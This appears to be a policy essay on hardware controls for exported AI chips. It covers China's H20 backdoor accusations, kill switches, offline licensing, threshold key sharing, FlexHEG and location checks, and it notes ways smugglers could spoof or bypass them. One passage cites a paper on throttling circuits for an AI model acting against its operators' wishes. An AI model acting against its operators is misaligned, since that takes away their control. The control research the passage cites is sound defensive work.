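On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20. Washington had blocked sales of the chip in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. Nvidia denied that there were any backdoors.

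The CAC cited only unnamed American experts and a call by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. English versions of its statement differ on what the experts claimed. In TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), they said that Nvidia's chips have mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), they said only that Nvidia's technology for these purposes was mature, which is a much weaker claim because it does not say the chips contain that technology. Neither version includes a test result or identifies a suspect component.

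A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs estimated that any fine for Nvidia would not exceed 500,000 yuan. Nvidia had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened a review of the US memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023, and Micron failed it less than two months later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and other companies became wary of them too.

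In July, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that foreign-made chips might contain deliberate backdoors (Geopolitechs dates the notice to the 21st, others to the 15th). On the weekend of 9 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster, published a long attack on the H20. According to Schneider and Zhang's *H20 Hate From Official China*, the article claimed that the hardware might shut itself down when a physical condition crossed a threshold, that someone might have modified the start-up firmware, and that updates to Nvidia's software might introduce hidden vulnerabilities. Someone could build a backdoor in any of these ways, but the article did not demonstrate any of them in an H20. It also called the chip outdated and bad for the environment.

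*People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to The Sun. The demand is hard to meet because a manufacturer cannot easily prove that a chip has no undisclosed circuits.

Then Reuters reported on 13 August that US officials had been secretly using tracking devices to catch smugglers. Schneider and Zhang thought this partly vindicated China's security services, and wrote that the devices were in the chips. Durdu, in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, says they were in chip *shipments*. If she is right, the devices gave nobody any power over the chips. She cites them as evidence that officials can catch smugglers without building surveillance into the hardware.

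Chinese authorities had meanwhile been sending companies notices that discouraged use of the H20. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cites people familiar with the notices, who said the guidance was strongest for government and national-security work. A sincere fear of remote shutdown would matter most for such work.

The later restrictions look more like industrial policy. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that in September the CAC told Alibaba and others to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In January 2026, Beijing paused purchases of the more powerful H200 while it considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips too, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. By May it was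 blocking both the H20 and the H200, although Washington had approved sales. Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia* quotes Donald Trump's explanation that the Chinese wanted to develop their own chips. In November, The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) still described H200 sales to China as small and Beijing as slow to approve buyers.

Schneider and Zhang think several parts of the Chinese state had their own reasons to oppose the H20. The security services distrust foreign technology, the industrial ministries want customers for Huawei, and the diplomats did not want to owe Washington anything for lifting the ban. Chinese companies seem to have been much less worried, even after months of official warnings about American backdoors. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) cites sources at Nvidia who said Chinese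 firms had ordered about two million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

The affair is therefore poor evidence that the H20 had a kill switch, and only modest evidence that fear of one drives buyers away. It does show that a proposal can cause diplomatic harm before anyone builds the mechanism, since the CAC could point to a bill in Congress to make its accusation, without having a defective chip.

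### Would allied buyers turn away?

American trade associations predict that mandated controls would push foreign customers to other suppliers. Durdu likewise warns that the US would lose its allies' trust, but she does not name an ally that has cancelled an order or changed its purchasing rules. China's restrictions on Nvidia's chips are weak evidence for either prediction, because China is a rival with a domestic industry to protect and it imposed them when no US mandate was in force.

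Allied buyers would also need another supplier. AMD and Intel are American too, so switching to them would not avoid a US mandate. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, had serious limits in 2025. Schneider and Zhang quote a Financial Times report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to delay a model because it could not train it on Huawei's chips. They also judged that Huawei could not supply even China's own cloud companies. A European or Gulf buyer that disliked a US control would probably have bought the American chips anyway, and perhaps asked its government to fund an alternative.

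That could change as other suppliers improve. Antena 3 cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will supply 86% of China's AI-chip market in 2030, though this reflects Beijing's policy at least as much as buyers' preferences. Better evidence may come from Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence at specialist cloud providers outside the US. If those providers start buying elsewhere, the trade associations will have an actual example to cite. That example would still be about tracking, and buyers have much stronger reasons to resist a control that can stop their machines.

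The sovereignty objection applies even if sales do not fall. A government with no alternative supplier may keep buying the chips and become more exposed to whoever holds the key.

### The reply: divide the key

Supporters of chip controls argue that the alternative could also intrude on people's liberties. CNAS (2024) argues that without export controls, keeping advanced AI from malicious users could require an intrusive surveillance regime that would damage democratic values. Mechanisms in the hardware might offer a better trade-off. The comparison is reasonable if governments would otherwise resort to such surveillance, but it leaves open who should control the mechanism.

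One answer is that nobody should control the key alone. In threshold signing, several parties hold shares of a signing key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to produce a valid signature. For example, the United States, the European Union, Japan, India and the chip's manufacturer could each hold a share, with any three of the five able to sign together.

If the secret key is 7, for example, it can be hidden in the formula 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*². The five parties receive as their shares the values of the formula for *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three parties can recover the key. The first three would calculate (3 × 12) − (3 × 23) + 40 = 7. Two parties cannot recover it, because infinitely many such curves pass through any two of the points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares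 reveal nothing about the key. Each party signs with its own share, and software combines the partial signatures into one that the chip can check, so the parties never have to assemble the whole key.

Requiring three of five parties to cooperate makes it harder for one government to act alone, and a thief would have to break into three organisations. The choice of parties matters as much as the number. The Clipper chip's designers also split each unit key, but between two agencies of the same government, so the split gave little protection against that government. If the three parties are the United States, an American manufacturer and a close ally, the arrangement may have the same weakness.

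The right threshold depends on the mechanism, because a kill switch needs signatures to stop chips and licensing needs them to keep chips running. With five parties, the numbers move in opposite directions:

| Signatures required | Parties needed to stop chips with a kill switch | Parties needed to stop chips by refusing a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
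| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If every member had to sign each license renewal, any one member could shut down every licensed chip by not signing. Designers could instead require four signatures for a shutdown and two for a renewal, but then two friendly governments could keep renewing a smuggler's licenses.

Public logs would address secret abuse. The authority would publish each licence, command and rule change in a record that nobody can alter, and chips would reject anything without proof of an entry. A company could see whether its rivals got longer licences. The log would also need to record applications and refusals, or an official could ignore a request without leaving a trace. Logging makes abuse easier to challenge, but it would not restart a chip that had been wrongly disabled.

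### Multilateral control in the FlexHEG proposal

Petrie and colleagues apply shared control on a much larger scale in their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. In this design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" that supervises it. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could hold the power to set and change the rules the guarantee processor enforces. States could require joint approval for large training runs.

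Several features address fears of abuse. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. Customers' work would stay encrypted. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a mechanism would erase the chip's secrets and could also destroy the chip. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Petrie and colleagues also want the processor to install firmware updates regularly, perhaps every three months, and to block the chip if an update does not arrive. This keeps security fixes and rules current, but it gives the signatories the same power as a licensing body. If the states fall out and cannot agree on an update, chips around the world could stop. The possible baseline rules include "irrevocably allowed workloads", which would limit the damage if the chip kept running them after updates stopped.

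Requiring a quorum of states to approve a shutdown could stop Washington from switching off European chips on its own, but it offers little protection to a company or dissident that all the member governments dislike. Civil-liberties advocates would want some of the key shares held by others, such as courts or independent institutions. States might be reluctant to give them a say over international security.

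Legal compulsion can also bypass the arrangement. Anderson worried that courts or government agencies could take over remote control of people's PCs without their knowledge. Suppose changing a rule requires three signatures, but the manufacturer alone can sign the firmware that counts them. A government with power over the manufacturer could order it to issue firmware that accepts one signature, and forbid it to tell anyone. To prevent this, the chip would have to require the same three signatures and public log entry for every firmware update, including urgent security fixes. Those fixes would take longer to reach customers, and the manufacturer would have to give up sole control of its firmware.

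## The case for offline licensing

A kill switch needs a channel that carries commands to the chip. An attacker can try to take over that channel, and a smuggler can cut it. Offline licensing needs no such channel, because the chip stops or slows by default when its licence expires, so there is no remote shutdown command for anyone to send.

James Petrie, who co-wrote the FlexHEG proposal, has published two detailed designs for offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie 2024) describes a version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie 2025) describes one that builds thousands of copies of the check into the chip's circuits. He calls the second design a deadman's switch, like the pedal that a train driver has to keep pressed. He chose it because regulators have no reliable way to send an "off" signal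 to a chip that may be in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Removing the command channel also means that a thief who steals the licensing key can only keep chips running, whereas the key to a kill switch would let them stop chips. As a safeguard, Petrie's firmware checks that the allowance in a licence is not negative. Smugglers would pay well for a licensing key, but an attacker who wanted to shut down a hospital would have to destroy the licensor's keys or block new licences until the old ones ran out.

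Licensing would make smuggling harder mainly because someone would have to keep making false applications to the regulator for as long as the chips ran. Without it, the shell companies that Grunewald described can fool a supplier once and then vanish. If an inspector found chips missing, the regulator could stop renewing their licences. But a licence does not show where a chip is. A shell company that stayed in business could forward requests from China and send the licences back, which is one reason to combine licensing with the unannounced inspections that Petrie also recommends.

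Regulators could also withhold licences more widely if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls offline licensing "a controllable pause button" and proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set the quotas. Chipmakers might gain too. Petrie thinks governments could let them sell licensed chips to customers whom export controls now exclude.

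### From request to expiry

The published designs differ in detail. A chip that combined Petrie's random requests with the low-speed fallback in RAND's 2024 proposal would work like this:

1. The chip generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The owner sends the nonce and the chip's identity number to the licensor.
2. The licensor decides whether the owner may use the chip. If so, it issues a licence containing the identity number, the nonce and an allowance of work, and signs it with a private key.
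3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built in, and checks that the identity number and nonce are its own.
4. The chip adds the allowance to a meter and runs at full speed while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip drops to a small fraction of its speed. It generates a new nonce and waits for another licence.

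The nonce stops an owner from reloading the same licence, and the identity number stops them from sharing one licence among thousands of chips. The signature prevents forgery, because the public key on the chip can be used to check signatures but not to make them, so the owner gains nothing by extracting it. The meter limits how much work one approval allows, and the fallback makes an expired chip hardly worth stealing.

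Petrie suggests that owners of air-gapped chips, which have no connection to outside networks, could apply for licences by email or through a web portal, then carry them in on a storage device. Some companies, including Nvidia, already do something similar. Customers who license Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among several virtual machines can run a local licence server with no connection to Nvidia, download the licences from a portal and upload them by hand.

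Suppose a regulator wants a licence to last 30 days on a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second. The licence would have to allow 2.592 × 10^21 operations. A chip that averaged 40% of its top speed would take 75 days to use them up. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A training run of that size would use up about 38,600 such licences, so a regulator could spot it only by looking at all of an owner's licences together.

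Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, instead of operations. Every AI chip can count cycles, and the count closely tracks running time, which is enough for a scheme that only enables or disables chips. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little over eight days on an Nvidia A100 running at 1.41 billion cycles a second.

O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, including energy use and data moved to and from memory. Using several meters makes tampering harder, because the chip can compare the readings. Petrie notes that a mismatch would have to carry a penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the licence. An honest owner with a faulty meter would then face the same penalty.

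### How far an expired chip should slow down

In RAND's proposal, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a current licence drops to 1% of its performance. The chip in the example above would then need more than eight years to do a month's work. A smuggler would need 100 chips with expired licences to match one licensed chip, while an honest owner whose renewal was late could still run small jobs. Both of Petrie's designs stop the chip from working altogether, which is harsher on the honest owner.

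Ansari reports that RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock features already built into their processors. Nvidia's licensing for shared GPUs is another commercial precedent. Nvidia says that when software enforces the licences, an unlicensed machine gets full capacity for 20 minutes before its performance drops.

These products show that business customers will put up with licence checks and that vendors can run them. They are weak evidence that the checks would stop a smuggler. A company that wants technical support and future purchases from Intel has little reason to attack a licence check, and if it did defeat one, Intel would at worst lose some revenue. A critic on the blog struct (2024) likens on-chip governance to digital rights management, the technology that film and music companies use to restrict copying. In both cases, the device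 has to enforce a rule against the person who possesses it.

### The firmware version

Petrie's 2024 design relies on three security features that are already fairly common:

- **Firmware verification** makes the chip reject start-up code that the manufacturer has not signed. Without it, an owner could install firmware that lacked the licence check.
- **Rollback protection** stops an owner from reinstalling an old version that the manufacturer signed before it added the check. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only go up.
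- **Secure non-volatile memory** keeps its contents when the power is off and is hard for the owner to alter. It holds the chip's identity number and a record of used licences.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes the first two features. Petrie infers the third, because the chip has to store the minimum version number somewhere. He could not tell how much of that memory was still free.

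The basic version of this design needs the free space because it uses numbered licences instead of nonces. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than the last one used. The chip may have to set one bit permanently for each licence so that the owner cannot reverse the record, and Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are available. Monthly licences for five years would use 60 bits, but daily licences would use more than 1,800. He would use nonces on a chip without suitable memory.

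The choice between numbers and nonces also affects what happens in an emergency. An owner can store several numbered licences in advance, so an outage at the licensor need not interrupt work. But an owner who stockpiles them can also keep the chips running after a regulator has ordered a pause. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

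Both of Petrie's designs discard any unused allowance when a chip loses power, so every restart requires a new licence. With nonces, the owner cannot obtain that licence in advance, because the chip has not yet generated the number that the licensor must sign. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need new licences for all of them before resuming full operation. This is a serious drawback for hospitals and other users that need to recover quickly.

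Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version would take six, and that in the best case chipmakers could deploy offline licensing within a year. He thought the changes were probably simpler than the cryptocurrency-mining restrictions that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because a licence check does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. He admitted that such estimates are hard to make without unpublished details of the chips.

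The update could reach chips already sold, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie proposes making it compulsory where the law allows, and otherwise making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Those conditions would not persuade someone with smuggled chips, who has no warranty or export approval to lose.

He sees the firmware version as a first step. Later hardware could use the same licence format, so regulators could set up the application process while chipmakers worked on stronger protection. CNAS recommends a similar order for physical security. It would start with chips that show lasting evidence of tampering, which suits places inspectors can visit, and aim for tamper-proof chips in later generations.

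### Ten thousand locks on one chip

If the licence check is in one place, an owner has to defeat it only once per chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. It also does a minor but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing this work when its allowance reaches zero. The chip's calculations then go wrong, which makes the chip useless even though most of its circuits still work.

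An attacker normally needs to find only one weakness. Petrie wants to change this, so that an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and then repeat the work on every chip. He mainly wants to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. His more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that attacks its chips openly, but it is much less certain that any on-chip control could do so.

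The blocks would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add protection against attackers who interfere with the circuit or measure its power use. Smartcard and payment-terminal makers have found that such protection takes area, power and design effort. Area matters least, because blocks three times as large would still occupy only 1.5% of the chip. The extra design work could be a bigger obstacle, since companies that do not want the feature would have to do it.

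Issuing the licences could also be difficult. To show that nonces would not repeat, Petrie assumes a million chips, five years of use and two licences per block per day. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the licensor would sign about 36 trillion licences in those five years, and the chance that a new 128-bit nonce matched any earlier one would be about 1 in 10^25. But the licensor would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Even if each block received only one licence a month, it would have to sign nearly 4,000 a second.

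No committee could approve these licences one by one, so computers would have to sign them automatically, and the licensor could not keep its key in a vault between renewals. If several governments shared the key, each would need its own automated signing system, and those systems would be exposed to hackers. Designers could reduce the load by using fewer blocks, but an owner would then have fewer to defeat. Longer licences would also reduce it, but a pause would take longer to take effect.

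Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block, so that one discovery, such as a way to break the signature method with a quantum computer, would not unlock the whole chip. One kind uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 secret bits in the block, and the licensor keeps a copy. Each request specifies 50 of those bits, and a valid licence has to supply them. After about 100 licences over five years, an owner who had saved every one would know at most half of the secret, and would typically be missing 25 of the next 50 bits. If the block allowed one guess a second, trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) combinations of the missing bits would take about a year.

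These blocks do not rely on a mathematical problem that someone might solve, but the licensor has to keep every block's secrets. Those secrets would form another central database of keys, like the one that worried Blaze in the Clipper chip. Someone who stole the licensor's database could unlock chips but could not use it to read anyone's data.

### Slowing a chip by degrees

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026) describes circuits for slowing an AI model that may be acting against its operators' wishes, without shutting down everything else on the same machine. The paper does not propose licensing, but a licensing scheme could use the same circuits to slow a chip when its owner is late to renew, which would be a milder penalty than stopping it completely.

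Their approach is to starve the processor of data by restricting its fast internal memory. They simulated an A100 running the calculations of large language models, which have two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and in decode it writes its answer piece by piece. Two of the four controls they selected have a strong effect on one phase and almost none on the other:

| Control at its strongest setting | Performance lost in prefill | Performance lost in decode |
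|---|---|---|
| Shared cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay raised eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| Cache output rate cut to one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Access to each core's own fast memory cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

The controls add little circuitry. The largest needs about 10,700 flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit each, and the smallest needs none. The three controls aimed at prefill took 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles to settle at the new speed. Ma and Forzani convert the slowest result to about 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a licence, though 80,000 cycles take less than 60 microseconds at the A100's clock rate.

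They also tested six other kinds of work, including scientific computing and graphics. These mostly slowed much less than the language models, although one simulation program was sensitive to the restriction on each core's memory. By contrast, switching off processor cores slowed nearly everything. A regulator could therefore penalise an unlicensed AI company while doing less harm to other users of the same chips, an advantage that neither RAND's proposal nor Petrie's offers.

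But an 80% cut in a chip's speed may be too weak to stop smuggling, because a smuggler could make up for it with five times as many chips. Combining two controls might not help much, since most pairs slowed the chip less than their separate effects would suggest. Ma and Forzani studied only models in use, so their results do not show how much the controls would slow training. They also assumed that an attacker cannot alter the hardware, and nobody has built the circuits into a chip.

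Ma and Forzani suggest triggering the slowdown with either a detector on the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. The signed message would bring back the command channel that offline licensing is supposed to remove. A licensing scheme could avoid this by triggering the slowdown when the license expires, and it could apply the slowdown in stages. An owner whose renewal was a day late might lose a fifth of the chip's speed at first, which would leave time to resolve a mistake.

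### What exists and what is only on paper

Ansari's survey of April 2026 grades hardware mechanisms by readiness. The parts of a licensing system are in very different states:

| Readiness | What has reached it |
|---|---|
| Already in use | Signed firmware and rollback protection on the H100, performance counters, commercial feature licences, legal duties to report large training runs |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Remote attestation that builds on existing confidential computing |
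| Needs research and has no working prototype | Tamper-resistant metering, licences enforced by hardware, embedded off-switches |
| Concept only | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

None of the licensing designs has therefore reached the prototype stage. The throttling controls have got only as far as a simulator.

Ansari based the ratings on published literature, so they would not reflect any private work at Nvidia. Where sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating. His categories also have no separate entry for firmware licensing, which could be closer to use than hardware enforcement because Petrie designed it around features that the H100 appears to have. But Petrie estimated two years ago that a proof of concept would take three months, and no one has publicly demonstrated one.

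The H100 already counts operations, memory traffic and power use, but counting alone does not enforce a licence. RAND suggested adding limits that a licence would set. Ansari thinks this is the cheapest route but the weakest against a hostile owner, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. He would use them first for domestic rules, where cloud companies are cooperative. For international agreements, he prefers FlexHEG's enclosed guarantee processor.

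*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, recommends that the US government phase in its requirements, because chipmakers could introduce location checks quickly but might need years of research to make some of the other mechanisms secure.

### The costs its designers admit

The biggest drawback, as Petrie acknowledges, is that new hardware takes years to reach the market and displace older chips. O'Gara and colleagues regard mechanisms that require major design changes as less promising because chipmakers keep selling large numbers of chips without them in the meantime. Supporters who want licensing soon therefore have to rely on firmware, which gives weaker protection against an owner with physical access.

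The second drawback is reduced reliability. Petrie concedes that flaws in the security blocks could stop legitimate owners from using their chips, but says chipmakers can manage this with the methods they use for other circuits. The risk grows with the number of blocks. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing and one failure could spoil the chip's results, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail, or about 100 chips in a cluster of 10,000. Chipmakers could add spare circuits to take over from failed blocks, but they would have to ensure that owners could not use the spares to bypass the licence check.

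Owners of air-gapped data centres have another reason to object, because the chip has to send its nonces out of the facility. Petrie puts this at about 10 kilobytes. For 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces, the total would be 160 kilobytes per request. Petrie acknowledges that security teams may worry about secret data leaving the same way. An inspector cannot easily distinguish random nonces from encrypted data.

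Finally, outsiders have to trust key provisioning, the process by which the manufacturer puts keys into the chips. In Petrie's main design, the public key is part of the circuit, so a firmware update cannot replace it. A buyer still has to believe that the key belongs to the authority named in the agreement and that the manufacturer has not added a second one. If the factory stores secret keys in the blocks, the buyer also has to believe that nobody there kept a copy. Petrie says this trust would depend on detailed investigation of the design, manufacturing and key provisioning, which a foreign customer could not carry out without the chipmaker's help.

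## The case for location checks with no power to disable

Some supporters of chip controls accept most of the case against kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund repeats Nvidia's slogan that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips and adds, "Neither do we." It wants exporters to verify where their advanced chips are and not interfere with them in any other way. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen would report from the wrong place or stop reporting, but it would keep working.

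Think tanks with different politics have taken up the idea. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, complained that Americans can follow a pizza to their door but not an advanced chip once it leaves the country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips to China (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total AI computing power.

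A location check might catch smuggling like that alleged in a case from October 2026. US authorities arrested a man and accused him of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork that gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). If the chips had responded to a check once plugged in, it would have shown that they were much too far from either country.

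### How a timed reply bounds a chip's location

A location check measures how long a chip's signed reply takes to reach a trusted server, which sets a maximum distance between them. The server's message contains a random number, so the owner cannot answer with a recording of an earlier reply. The reply time gives the radius of a circle around the server, and when several servers run the check, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Delaying the reply only makes the circles bigger, and Dorsey points out that an unusually large possible area is itself suspicious.

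The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025), a defence of the bill by another Washington think tank, describes a version with a dozen or more servers. It puts the median error at about 60 miles and calls this precise enough to identify the country almost perfectly. That is optimistic for places such as Hanoi, which is less than 100 miles from the Chinese border, because half of the estimates would be off by more than the median. For Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, where many of the known smuggling cases begin, 60 miles is easily good enough.

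### Four claims and the replies to them

The Fund claims that location checks would not create a backdoor, kill switch or spyware, and would need no new hardware. The claim about kill switches is the easiest to accept, because a server that sends pings can only request a response, and a chip that doesn't respond keeps running.

The Fund's answer to concerns about backdoors relies heavily on the owner's control of the software, and critics object that this control would let owners spoof a chip's location. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, says owners could easily disable the pings or route them through proxy networks. Hoefer is a government-relations strategist, not an engineer, and he overstates what a proxy can do. If a chip in Shenzhen answers through a computer in Singapore, the signal still has to travel about 2,600 kilometres each way. Light takes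 17 milliseconds to make that round trip, while a chip in Singapore could answer a local server in one or two.

There are better ways to fool a location check. The 60-mile estimate assumes that signals travel at ordinary internet speeds, which are much slower than light, so an owner with an unusually direct line could make a chip seem closer than it is. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could answer the check from anywhere, so Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead.

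The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software checks are easier to spoof than tamper-proof hardware would be. It still expects them to deter large projects, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This is a good argument if spoofing takes separate physical work on each chip, but a poor one if it can be done through the network, because one fast connection can serve a whole building.

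Hoefer is right that an owner can switch the software off, so the check needs a rule for chips that stop responding. Smugglers will disconnect their chips from the internet if regulators ignore such cases, but regulators who investigate every case will spend much of their time on broken machines and network faults.

Air-gapped sites complicate location checks, because their chips are offline for legitimate reasons. The Fund replies that the Chip Security Act lets such sites use on-site audits and inventories instead, or certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. This answers the complaint that these sites could not comply, but it also gives smugglers a reason to claim that their data centres are air-gapped, and audits can be fooled. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy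 servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. An inspector could counter this by using a laptop to have each chip sign a random number on the spot, which needs no internet connection.

The claim about spyware is true of a bare location check, which needs none of the customer's data. Hoefer worries that the reports would together reveal sensitive sites. The Fund cites a precision of a 50-mile radius, which is too coarse to identify a building, but a list of how many chips each customer runs in each region would interest competitors and foreign spies. The Fund answers that chipmakers already collect more revealing data, such as power use that could show when a customer is training a model. This is a fair defense of a check that collects only location, but it is much less reassuring if the check is bundled with a tool that also collects the more revealing data,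 as Nvidia's is.

A correct location may also reveal little about who is using the chip. A GPU in Singapore, to use Hoefer's example, could be serving a US company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres instead of buying chips. Every chip in such a data centre would pass a location check. The US government has started to deal with this separately, through rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. Those rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, which a location check can't establish.

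The Foundation for American Innovation describes a working prototype of a location check on an H100, which a small team of generalist software engineers built in a few weeks from off-the-shelf software. This is good evidence that a basic check can run on existing chips. It does not show that the check would survive an attack by a well-funded owner, and the Foundation says hardware that could withstand one would probably need much more research.

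### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has built a product that does part of this job. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the company had been demonstrating it privately for some months. It was an optional software update that estimated a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time, and was looking at ways to support two older generations. According to Infobae, the company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would be useful against smuggling.

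The product became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia (2026) presented it mainly as a way to keep large data centres running well. The service sends Nvidia data on power, temperature, memory errors and how busy the chips are. Nvidia developed it with feedback from early users including Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out AI chips.

Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour, and that Nvidia designed it this way to head off fears of a kill switch. Jacobs doubts that the tool would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

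Nvidia removed some of that choice a year later. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. Everyone else could still refuse, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

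The 30 November decision then extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud providers) outside the US. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no mention of penalties for providers that fail to comply.

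Nvidia's total of more than 100,000 GPUs shows that the software works on real fleets, but it is small compared with Epoch AI's estimate of the chips already smuggled. The comparison is rough because Epoch counts in H100-equivalents, and one newer chip counts as several. A bigger problem is that the companies that enrolled while the tool was voluntary were probably those with the least to hide. The new rule should bring in some less willing companies, but it does not seem to cover a shell company that buys chips outright and does not pose as a cloud provider.

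The tool's cryptographic attestation also does not cover the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could close at least part of this gap with more software.

The requirement also weakens the Fund's reply on privacy. To prove where their chips are, the neoclouds will have to share data about how hard the chips are working, unless Nvidia lets them send less than the standard program collects. A rival could avoid this by designing a check for location alone.

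### Is it feasible, and what would it cost?

The chip industry's main public objection is still to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", as the Semiconductor Industry Association put it in March 2026. Part of this objection doesn't apply to the bill, which also accepts inspections and sworn statements.

It is also doubtful that location checks are "new". In 2025, Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge who said that Google already tracked the location of the AI chips in its data centres for security. "Untested" is the most defensible of the three adjectives. Google's tracking doesn't show whether the checks can withstand cheating, because Google has no reason to fake the location of its own chips. No public trial has tested the H100 prototype or Fleet Intelligence against an owner who wants to cheat. Trade associations have also asked for validation at a global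 scale before any mandate. The Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide that validation. A government could start with a few thousand exported chips and pay independent researchers to try to fake their locations.

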